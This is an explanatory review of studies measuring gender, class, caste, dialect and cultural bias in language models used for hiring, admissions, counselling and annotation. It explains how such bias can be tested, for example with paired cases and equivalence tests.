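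The average gap in scores was close to zero because women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones, and these gaps cancelled out. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. The average gap in suggested pay was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, which is far smaller than the gap in real wages.

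Small differences in scores can still determine who makes a shortlist. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should check each occupation separately.

The emphasis of the research seems to have changed. An earlier abstract on the CV of Kenza Elass, one of the researchers, said simply that the models discriminate against women.

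### Why the results disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that women's names had a significant advantage in only 11.1% of their comparisons. The study is two years old and used embedding models, which turn a CV and a job advert into lists of numbers and measure how close those lists are. A model that answers questions about a CV works differently and may have a different bias.

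Even models of a similar age can show different gender biases. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, had mid-sized open models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job adverts from India's national careers portal. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, eWeek reports. But The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring* (2025) notes that Llama-3 had a wage gap of about 15 log points in women's favour, meaning that the jobs for which it recommended women paid roughly 16% more than those for which it recommended men.

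A model's age can't explain every difference between test results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men scored lower than comparable applicants. If GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the general pattern, it favoured women in this test and men in the one by Gao and colleagues.

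**The mix of occupations.** Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that women were less likely to get a callback in male-dominated occupations and more likely to get one in occupations associated with women. But Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested more than 14,000 CVs in Mexico, found that the effect of gender varied by occupation and favoured women for the post of chief financial officer. A tester therefore can't safely predict the direction of a gap from the share of women in a job.

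A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. If a model would give every woman 80.1 marks and every man 80, the difference is trivial, but the model will choose the woman every time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) made 22 models choose between two CVs, showing each pair twice with the names swapped. The models preferred the CVs with women's names, but when they rated each CV separately, women's scores were only negligibly higher. An employer should therefore test a model the way it will be used, whether that is ranking applicants against each other or marking them separately.

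When a model chooses between two applicants, the order in which they are listed can affect the result much more than gender does. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the applicant in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. If both orders were equally common, these figures imply that it chose the woman about 98% of the time when she was in the favoured position and 12% when she wasn't. A tester who always listed the woman in the same position would therefore find a large bias for or against her, nearly all of it due to order.

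**Names or stated gender.** The Bocconi researchers found that giving a name and stating gender explicitly sometimes had different effects. In Rozado's test, adding a gender field to the CVs increased the preference for women. A name is a weaker signal of gender, and it also suggests age, class and ethnicity. The tester should use whichever signal the real applications contain.

The Bocconi study used English and took the US labour market as its reference, so an employer in Madrid or Mumbai needs a local test. A job that mostly men do in one country may be mixed in another, and a model may be much less accurate about the names and qualifications common there.

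Most of this research tests models in the employer's role, but applicants use the same models. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which models gave the same candidate very different salary advice depending on the candidate's gender. If a model advises a woman to ask for less, she may end up with a lower salary even if the employer's software treats everyone alike, and the cause would not appear in any log of hiring decisions.

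### Do the two main studies of 2026 conflict?

Gao and colleagues report that most recent models favour women, while the Bocconi researchers report an average gap close to zero because gaps in opposite directions largely cancel out. Both results can be true. Suppose a model favours women by 3 points in 60% of adverts and men by 3 points in the rest. Its average gap is 0.6 points in favour of women, which is about what Gao and colleagues found for several models. They don't break down their results by occupation, so their data could contain this pattern. They also selected entry-level postings by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator", so their sample probably includes many office jobs that women often do.

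Occupation can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. To average 5.8 points, Claude 3 Haiku must have favoured women in most jobs or favoured them very strongly in some. The studies also used different prompts and different sets of models, which may account for part of the difference.

Splitting the data from Gao and colleagues by occupation would help, and three broad groups, for jobs done mostly by men, mostly by women and by both, would give much clearer results than 98 separate ones. Each of the 98 groups would have only about 490 pairs. A model that changes its answer in 4% of pairs would do so in about 20 of them, and McNemar's test uses only those 20. They would have to split at least 15 to 5 for the test to find a significant difference, which corresponds to a gap of 2 percentage points.

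### Telling the model to be neutral

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to ignore gender. In the Bocconi study, this left much of the bias in place, and Carrasco Farré says it was of almost no use. Asking the model to favour women overcorrected, changing scores by more than 20%, several times the gap it was supposed to correct. It would also invite claims of direct discrimination from men.

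Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on such instructions. An operator that does should run the paired test with and without the instruction, because including it doesn't prove that the bias has gone. Masking has more support. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends hiding demographic information from the model while continuing to monitor the results for each group. The 81% classifier is a good reason to keep monitoring.

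### Artificial prompts and real tools

These experiments differ from real recruitment. Gao and colleagues gave the models the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but not the duties or requirements. With so little other information, a model may give more weight to a name. They also turned off the hidden reasoning of the newer OpenAI models, which an employer might leave on. A commercial tool may hide names, score CVs against a list of criteria, or combine several models. The Bocconi experiments likewise didn't follow real hiring or measure lost wages.

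So testing a model on its own can't establish whether a tool built on it is biased. But it can show that the model responds to gender when nothing else differs, which gives a buyer something specific to ask the vendor about. It is also an inexpensive way to compare models before buying and to check for changes after an update. The best test sends the pairs through the complete system, from the uploaded CV to the final ranking. An operator can do this without access to the model's inner workings.

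Privacy International's investigation shows that outsiders can test deployed platforms too, and that tests should look for more than gender bias. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. Identical CVs also received varying scores, which makes a gender gap harder to see in any single case. Random variation affects men and women alike and averages out over thousands of applications, but a consistent gap of 2% remains.

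Even a perfect paired test covers only the signals the tester changes. A model that marks down everyone with a career break will pass a test that changes only names, although the penalty falls mostly on women. The tester can measure that penalty with pairs that differ only in the break. Multiplying it by the difference between the shares of female and male applicants who have had a break gives an estimate of the average score gap it causes between women and men.

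## Testing for bias by social position

A tester can pair cases by class, as with gender, but class has no signal as clear as a first name. Researchers have tried surnames, fee waivers, caste names and plain labels such as "low-income", and their results seem to conflict. Some models favoured richer people, some favoured poorer ones, and several hardly changed their decisions.

### Choosing a signal and a control

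Signals of class vary from place to place. A surname that many people in Santiago recognise as upper-class means nothing to a recruiter in Warsaw. These signals also carry information about things other than class, so a gap in AI decisions between groups with different signals may have little to do with class.

The sociologists Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2016) sent fictitious applications with several signals of social class to 316 offices of US law firms. Some applicants had the surname Cabot and listed sailing, polo and classical music. Others had the surname Clark and listed an award for students on financial aid and an interest in country music. The firms invited 16% of the upper-class men to interview but only 1% of the lower-class men. They invited 4% of the upper-class women and 6% of the lower-class women, so a test with women's names alone would have missed the gap among men.

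A bundle of signals is hard to overlook, but it can't show which signal mattered. It makes sense to start with a bundle and, if a gap appears, test the signals one at a time. Each then needs a control that shares its other meanings:

| Signal | What else it may suggest | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | Ethnicity, region, or just rarity | Equally rare surnames with no link to class |
| School | Quality of teaching, religion | A school with similar results but poorer pupils |
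| Address | Ethnicity, length of commute | An equally distant area with a similar ethnic mix |
| Hobby | Gender, age, useful skills | A cheaper hobby that needs similar skills |
| Parent's job | Contacts in the trade | Jobs outside the applicant's field |
| Stated hardship | A request for help | A statement of average income |

Class can also be relevant to the decision. A benefits office has to consider income, and many US colleges give some credit to applicants who did well despite hardship. Before testing, the operator should write down how much weight class may have and in which direction. If an employer's policy gives it no weight, the expected difference between classes is zero. If a college gives credit for hardship, a preference for poorer applicants isn't a fault in itself, though an excessive one might be.

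### Elite surnames in Chile

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that link a surname with high status also favour people who have it. Chile suits this question because surnames there are a strong indicator of class. Earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago found that upper-class surnames formed a distinct cluster and were concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods.

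The test used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten chosen only for their rarity. The rare names were the control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might react to rarity instead of status. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

To measure the association between surnames and status, Abdullah X gave each of eight models only a surname and had it divide 100 probability points between ranked outcomes, such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight models gave high-status outcomes more points for elite surnames than for rare ones, and seven gave them significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

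To measure decisions, Abdullah X created 192 applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, each with four kinds of relevant evidence. Every model scored three versions of each application, one with an elite surname, one with a common surname and one with no name.

| Model | Association, elite minus common (points) | Decision, elite minus common (standard deviations) | Shown to be small? |
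|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Across the eight models, association and decision effect had a correlation of 0.20, which was far from statistically significant. This alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions differed so little that there was hardly any variation to predict. Comparing pairs of surnames within each model gave 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 provide more convincing evidence, since they had the strongest associations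 but their decisions barely changed.

Testing what a model associates with a name can't establish that the model discriminates, but it is still worth doing because it shows whether the model links the name to social position. Gemini clearly recognised the surnames as elite but didn't use them in its decisions. DeepSeek V3.2 may have associated little with those surnames.

Models also differ in whether they guess at all. When Abdullah X let the models answer that a surname wasn't enough information, four of them always gave that answer. Gemini guessed for every elite surname and for no others.

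Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications about 3 points lower with an elite or common surname than with no name, and nearly 6 points lower with a rare surname. This looks like a reaction to names in general, which would not have shown up in a comparison of elite with common surnames.

### Showing that an effect is small

Since a gap that isn't significant may still be large, a tester who wants to show that class hardly matters to a model needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data rule it out in both directions:

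t₁ = (d + δ) ÷ SE

t₂ = (d − δ) ÷ SE

Here d is the measured effect and SE is its standard error. In a large sample, the tester can call the effect small if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

Abdullah X set δ at 0.10 standard deviations before seeing the results. For DeepSeek V3.2, the published figures give a t₁ of about 6 and a t₂ of about −9, so it clearly passes. For GPT-5.4 Mini they give about 1.1 and −3.1, so it fails: the data rule out an advantage of 0.10 for elite surnames but not a disadvantage of that size. If the true effect is zero, about 370 applications instead of 192 would have given this model an 80% chance of passing. Llama 4 Maverick failed because its small preference for elite surnames was close to the margin and could be as large as 0.17.

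The differences need to be measured in standard deviations because the models used very different scales. A difference of 0.146 points was relatively large for Llama, whose scores varied little, while 0.536 points was small for Qwen.

Whether 0.10 is small enough depends on how selective the decision is. Suppose scores follow bell curves and elite applicants average 0.10 standard deviations higher. A cutoff that admits 10% of other applicants admits 11.9% of elite applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the cutoff admits only 1% of other applicants, it admits 1.3% of elite applicants, and the ratio drops to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. A tester should therefore set the margin based on the real selection rate.

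Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs, try an English version and test another provider of DeepSeek, but dropped these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore come from single runs, and the applications were invented and had complete evidence.

### Advice to students whose class the model knows

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects when the case stated a student's class outright. Six models each acted as an American school counsellor and chose one of four answers, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4. The case described a low-income, working-class, middle-class or affluent student, a member of one of ten other groups, or just "a student". Combining these descriptions with nine levels of detail, ten situations,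 ten versions of each case and three questions produced 243,000 responses across the six models.

When the case contained only the label, ratings for graduation planning were 0.59 lower for low-income students than for the plain "student", and 0.39 higher for affluent ones. In college counselling, the corresponding differences were 0.42 and 0.47.

The effect shrank when the models had more relevant information. For the class labels, the average difference, ignoring direction, was 0.31 with the label alone and 0.08 when the case also gave middling figures, such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance. Vague descriptions reduced the effect less. Across all the groups, the average difference was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

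More detail didn't remove the bias in every model or on every question. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings still differed from the control by 0.29 when it was given average grades. When asked why a student was struggling, the models attributed the problem to lack of effort more for working-class students than for the control if the description contained vague praise, but less if it contained average grades. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias overall, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between poor and affluent students.

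Poorer Americans do go to university less often. If a model knows nothing else about a student, that might excuse a lower prediction of where the student will end up, but it doesn't excuse a less ambitious recommendation. A good counsellor would ask for the student's grades, which the models couldn't do because the researchers required a single letter as the answer.

The unlabelled "student" is also an imperfect control. When the case contained vague criticism, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the control, so adding any label seems to affect the rating. Comparing low-income students directly with affluent ones avoids this problem.

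Open-ended advice can lean the same way. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had three small open models recommend master's programmes to 360 invented students of different nationalities, genders and economic classes. The researchers scored each university's prestige from 0 to 1 by its world ranking. Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for "high-class" students and 0.57 for "low-class" ones. Llama's averaged 0.90 and 0.79, and Gemma's 0.65 and 0.55. The students had asked where they had a good chance of acceptance, not what they could afford. It makes sense for an adviser to consider both cost and scholarships, but a prestige score can't show whether the models mentioned any scholarships.

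In *SocioEval* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI asked 13 models 240 questions without giving them proper evidence for an answer. One question was which of two people, identified only by class, should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. The researchers judged 1 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 240 answers biased, and 81 of Mistral Small's. The rate of biased answers was 25% for questions about lifestyle and 2% for questions about education.

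These figures partly measure how readily a model refuses, because refusals counted as unbiased. Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the time, and Mistral's less than 20%. Refusing is a good answer to such a question, but a model that refuses here could still mark down an applicant from a poor district when it reads a real CV, which doesn't state the applicant's class. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that bias was greatest between the most distant classes, which doesn't fit their numbers. The highest rate, 18.9%, was for upper class against upper-middle class, while the rate for upper class against working class was 10.6%.

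### College admissions that favour poorer applicants

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) found a strong preference for disadvantaged applicants. They used published statistics to create 30,000 realistic applicants to US colleges, then had four small open models admit or reject them at 60 institutions. One model, Llama, rejected nearly everyone. In the others, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87. This would raise a 20% chance of admission to between 32% and 59%. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect.

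Less direct signals slightly favoured richer applicants. The researchers divided postcodes into five bands by income, and each step up raised the odds by 3% to 8%. Applicants from private schools also did slightly better than those from public ones. A tester would therefore have found a slight preference for the rich by varying only the postcode, but a strong preference for the poor by varying only the fee waiver.

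US guidelines on holistic review allow admissions staff to weigh hardship as part of the whole application. But Nghiem and colleagues argue that the models often applied this idea too rigidly and turned down strong applicants who had no hardship to report. At the most selective colleges, when the prompt stated the acceptance rate, Gemma admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the lowest fifth by social position, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest fifth.

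The researchers also asked the models for a short justification with each decision. They state in the abstract that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally weakened. Asking for justifications did lead most models to reverse more rejections of poorer applicants, and Llama began to admit people at plausible rates. A college that wants its software to give reasons should therefore ask for them in the test as well.

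### Caste in India

Indian surnames often indicate caste, so a résumé can reveal it without stating it. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sets of 12 engineering résumés and asked for a shortlist of three. Each set had four surnames from the Scheduled Castes, four from the Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous peoples) and four from everyone else, assigned at random. Over 1,000 rounds, GPT-3.5 gave 84% of the places to the last group and GPT-4 gave it 64%, compared with a third under an even split. GPT-3.5 therefore selected 63% of the résumés from that group and 6% of those from the other two, an impact ratio of about 0.1.

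Both models are now old, and the researchers did not control for how rare the surnames were. The models may have favored surnames that appeared more often in their training text, though this would harm rejected applicants just as much. Showing the models three past hires, one from each group, reduced the shares to 43% and 37%.

Tests of newer models have mostly used explicit labels. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector, in English and in a mixture of Hindi and English. The prompts were identical except for a phrase giving one person's identity, and the identities included 24 castes. For each pair of castes, the researchers calculated

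gap = |a − b| ÷ [(a + b)/2] × 100%

where a and b are the two figures the model suggested. In English, the average gap between castes ranged from 8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model.

These gaps include the effects of harmless rewording as well as caste bias, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. GPT-5.4-mini's average gap was 28% to 31% whether the English prompts varied caste, religion, region, gender, disability or urban and rural location. This suggests much of the gap comes from general sensitivity to wording. Comparing prompts that state the same caste in different words would show how much.

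Nair and colleagues checked whether each model ranked the castes in a consistent order, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). In English, W ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 and was significant for eight of the nine models. Caste therefore seems to have some consistent effect, but a weak one. Even at a W of 0.27, the rankings from two prompts correlate at only about 0.25 on average. W also doesn't show which castes benefit. For some pairs, the researchers also measured which group was favored, including Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, and Dalits, the group once treated as untouchable. The clearest gaps there concerned intellectual disability and customers from villages, not caste.

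*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a smaller test of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked for the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes. When asked who was doing manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok named a Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname has historical ties to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude gave other names, but none of the models objected to the question.

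Gemini also deleted the word "Dalit" from a researcher's description of himself while polishing his email. This removed an identity he had chosen to state, and a test that compares scores would not detect it. The Center gives examples but no counts, so its evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Its comparison of two entrepreneurs, Sunita Kamble and Meena Sharma, changes the first name as well as the surname. The Center doesn't report any reply from the companies.

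In an earlier University of Washington test, seven of eight models produced significant amounts of biased text in conversations about race and caste, particularly caste. Testers who need more cases can use *FairI Tales*, by Nawale, Khan and colleagues, which provides 20,000 scenario templates covering 85 Indian identity groups.

### Why the results differ

An explicit label makes class the most noticeable thing in a case. A model may then respond with a stereotype, give credit for hardship or refuse to answer, which could explain why labels produced large effects in both directions. Surnames and postcodes mostly had smaller effects, but the Indian shortlists are a clear exception.

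The less evidence a model has, the more it has to infer. The Chilean applications were always complete, which probably helps explain why surnames hardly mattered. But more evidence doesn't remove an effect that comes from rewarding hardship. Nghiem and colleagues gave the models grades, test scores and activities, and a fee waiver still made a large difference.

The task also affects the results, because a forced choice amplifies small preferences, as Rozado found for gender. Abdullah X had each application scored separately, while Zaveri and Shah made the models pick three of 12 similar candidates. Zaveri and Shah also used models that were several generations older, so the task may explain only part of the difference in results.

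None of these studies varied the signal, the evidence and the task together on the same cases. An operator could do so with 200 of its own cases, each in a richer and a poorer version. It would test every combination of a label or a surname, brief or full details, and separate scores or a ranking. The eight combinations give 3,200 versions to judge, which costs little with a language model. The combination closest to real use should count most, and it may well be one with brief details. A busy adviser might type only that a low-income student wants to go to college, and the counselling models showed the largest class gaps on prompts like that.

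## Testing for cultural bias and loss of diversity

A language model can serve people from a culture badly without making any decision about them. It can misunderstand their language, give advice that suits someone else's customs, or push their writing towards a foreign style. Pairs of CVs would reveal none of this, so cultural bias needs several tests:

| Problem | Test | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
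| Worse service in some languages or dialects | The same questions in each language, marked by native speakers | Ratio of error rates between languages |
| Harsher judgements of people from a culture | Pairs of texts with the same content in two dialects | Share of pairs in which the decision changes, and in which direction |
| Answers that assume one culture's values | Open questions that name no country, with answers read by people from several cultures | Share of answers that take one culture's customs for granted |
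| Outputs that grow alike | Random assignment of users to write with or without the model | Change in similarity between groups; effective number of categories |

### Accuracy by language and region

The easiest way to compare a model's performance across languages is to translate an English exam, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model can therefore lose marks in the Yoruba version for not knowing American history, which is a poor measure of how well it serves Yoruba speakers. Model rankings also changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, so Singh and colleagues recommend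 reporting results for the two sets separately.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, started from local exams instead. They collected more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from school, university, professional and driving tests in 86 countries, then used GPT-5.5 to sort them by the kind of knowledge they require. These are some of the accuracy rates for questions in the original language, where guessing would give 25%:

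| Model | Same answer everywhere | Depends on the country's rules | Well-documented local fact | Fact found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 78% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 76% | 86% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 67% | 80% | 57% |

The four commercial models in the study were on average 14.5 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented ones. A model that accurately answers questions about a country's wars and presidents may be much less accurate on questions about its music or cooking.

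Overall scores are a poor guide for a buyer with particular users in mind. Gemini had the best average, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, significantly so in eight. Failures also cluster by country. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. The share was above 30% for a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Some of those questions may have a wrong answer in the key, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

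Asking every question in both the local language and English helps to find out why a model fails. A model that fails in both probably lacks the fact, while one that succeeds only in English probably struggles with the local language. But equal scores in the two languages can hide two opposite effects. On questions with the same answer everywhere, Llama 3.1 70B scored 10 points lower in the local language (57%) than in English (67%). On facts found mainly in local sources, it scored 45% in both. So the local language seems to improve recall of local facts by about 10 points, which offsets the model's weaker command of that language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports this combination of effects for nearly all of the roughly 80 models it covers.

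Translation errors could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 translated the *INCLUDE-2.0* questions into English, and people did not check every translation. Gemini scored 6 points lower in English even on questions with the same answer everywhere, which suggests that some questions lost meaning in translation.

Exams also leave out most of daily life. *BLEnD* (2024) is a benchmark of everyday questions, such as what time people usually have dinner. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 combinations of language and culture, with at least five local speakers supplying the accepted answers for each new one. GPT-4.1, by then an older model, answered 31% of the questions about Morocco correctly in Arabic and 43% in English. For Ireland, it answered 41% correctly in Irish and 60% in English, but for France it did better in the local language, with 79% in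 French and 67% in English. In the original benchmark, too, models generally did better in the local language for well-represented cultures and better in English for the rest. An answer has to match an accepted one almost exactly, so unusual spellings may have lowered the Moroccan score.

Unlike the methods above, a round-trip test checks how well a model writes. The model translates a text through several languages and back, and the result is compared with the original. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.0 for languages with plenty of training text and 79.4 for those with little. The next-best model dropped to 64.4 on the second group. The test is cheap because it needs no speakers of the languages. But it can miss errors, because a model may choose a wrong word on the way out and then translate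 it back to the original word.

AI can serve speakers of some dialects worse than other speakers of the same language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuation six models preferred after a passage in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All six tended to prefer standard American English. An autocomplete tool built on such a model would keep correcting African American English that was already grammatical.

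An operator can test its service with a few hundred real questions from users. Native speakers write each question in every language the service covers and mark the answers. Error rates show the gap between languages more clearly than accuracy does. If accuracy is 92% in English and 80% in Somali, the error rates are 8% and 20%, so Somali speakers get wrong answers 2.5 times as often.

### Dialect and judgements of people

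Sociolinguists have long tested prejudice by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, did the equivalent with 12 versions of five language models, the newest of them GPT-4. Part of their material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

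association of a word = average over pairs of log [P(word after the dialect text) ÷ P(word after the standard text)]

A positive score means that the model links the word more closely to dialect speakers. Hofmann and colleagues scored occupations in the same way and found that the models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. They then set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users.

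Asking the models directly about African Americans would have given the opposite impression. GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive when it was asked directly, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", but they included "suspicious" and "ignorant" when dialect was the only cue to race. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor and found that training on human preferences had made the openly expressed stereotypes more positive but left the hidden ones about as strong.

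No court would decide a case on one tweet, and those models are now obsolete. But the bias has outlasted them. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put yes-or-no questions to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 35 texts written in both varieties. The average differences were large:

| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that agree on the direction |
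|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

In the same study, every model rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, on average by 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. An employer that tested only names would have concluded that its software favoured minorities. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors look for most often, which seems plausible.

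Many employers do regard the dialect as unprofessional. Reflecting that convention might excuse the models' answers about tone, but hardly the ones about whether to hire the writer. A better objection to the findings is that the models may penalise all informal writing. Törnberg's results can't rule this out because he compared only two versions of each text. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general dislike of dialects or of non-standard English could explain their results, and concluded that it couldn't. A tester can settle the point for a particular system by adding a third version in casual standard English.

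*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found dialect bias outside American English, both in the traits models associated with dialect speakers and in their decisions about them. Where naming the dialect and writing in it had significantly different effects on the trait associations, naming it usually produced more bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found that naming the dialect increased bias, for every model and trait. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named a race, perhaps because preference training covers racial labels better than dialect labels. As with gender, the format also affects the amount of bias, so the test should use the same format as the real system.

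Good pairs start from real dialect writing, which a fluent speaker then rewrites in the standard language. Rewriting standard text in dialect tends to produce a caricature with too many dialect features. McNemar's test then works as it does for names.

### Calculating a distance from survey answers

To find out whose values a model expresses, researchers usually give it a survey that people in many countries have already answered. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with a European one. They calculated a distance between each of five GPT models and each of 107 countries and territories:

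1. Tell the model that it is an average human being and ask it ten survey questions, for instance how important God is in its life and whether most people can be trusted.
2. Put the answers on a common scale by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation.
3. Combine the ten results into two weighted sums. A method called principal component analysis chooses the weights that preserve as much as possible of the variation between countries. One sum runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values.
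4. Rescale the sums to get a position (x, y) on a map. Repeat with ten wordings of the instruction and average the positions.
5. Measure the straight line to the country's position:

d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

A model at (2, 1) and a country at (−1, −1) are √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 apart. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries was 2.42, ranging from 0.20 for Finland to 4.10 for Jordan. When Tao and colleagues told it to answer as someone born and living in a given country, the average fell to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43, so the model seems to have replaced its default answers with an exaggerated version of how a Finn would answer.

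### How far to trust these distances

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such scores reflect the test's design as much as the model. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of World Values Survey and Pew Research questions with the answers people gave in each country. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

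Earlier work found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, the model picked it every time.

They also found that models told to answer as people from a country didn't answer like those people. Even with an optimised prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 1.94 times the gap between countries. Part of this is probably unavoidable, because a country's average can be 2.3 on a four-point scale, while a model, like any single citizen, has to choose a whole number.

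Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompt wordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country. Two of the models refused some questions and couldn't be placed on the map. One of these, AceGPT, which was trained for Arabic speakers, refused a question about how proud it was of its nationality.

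The 42% is less serious than it sounds because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it is high whenever all the models give similar answers. It shows that a tester often can't tell which of two models is closer to Jordan, but it isn't evidence that either might be close. Adding the two kinds of spread together also overstates the noise if they are independent, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge.

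The main finding held up. All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported. Khan and colleagues write that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. So a general lean towards Western values is fairly well established, at least for questions in English, but a ranking of models by country deserves very little trust.

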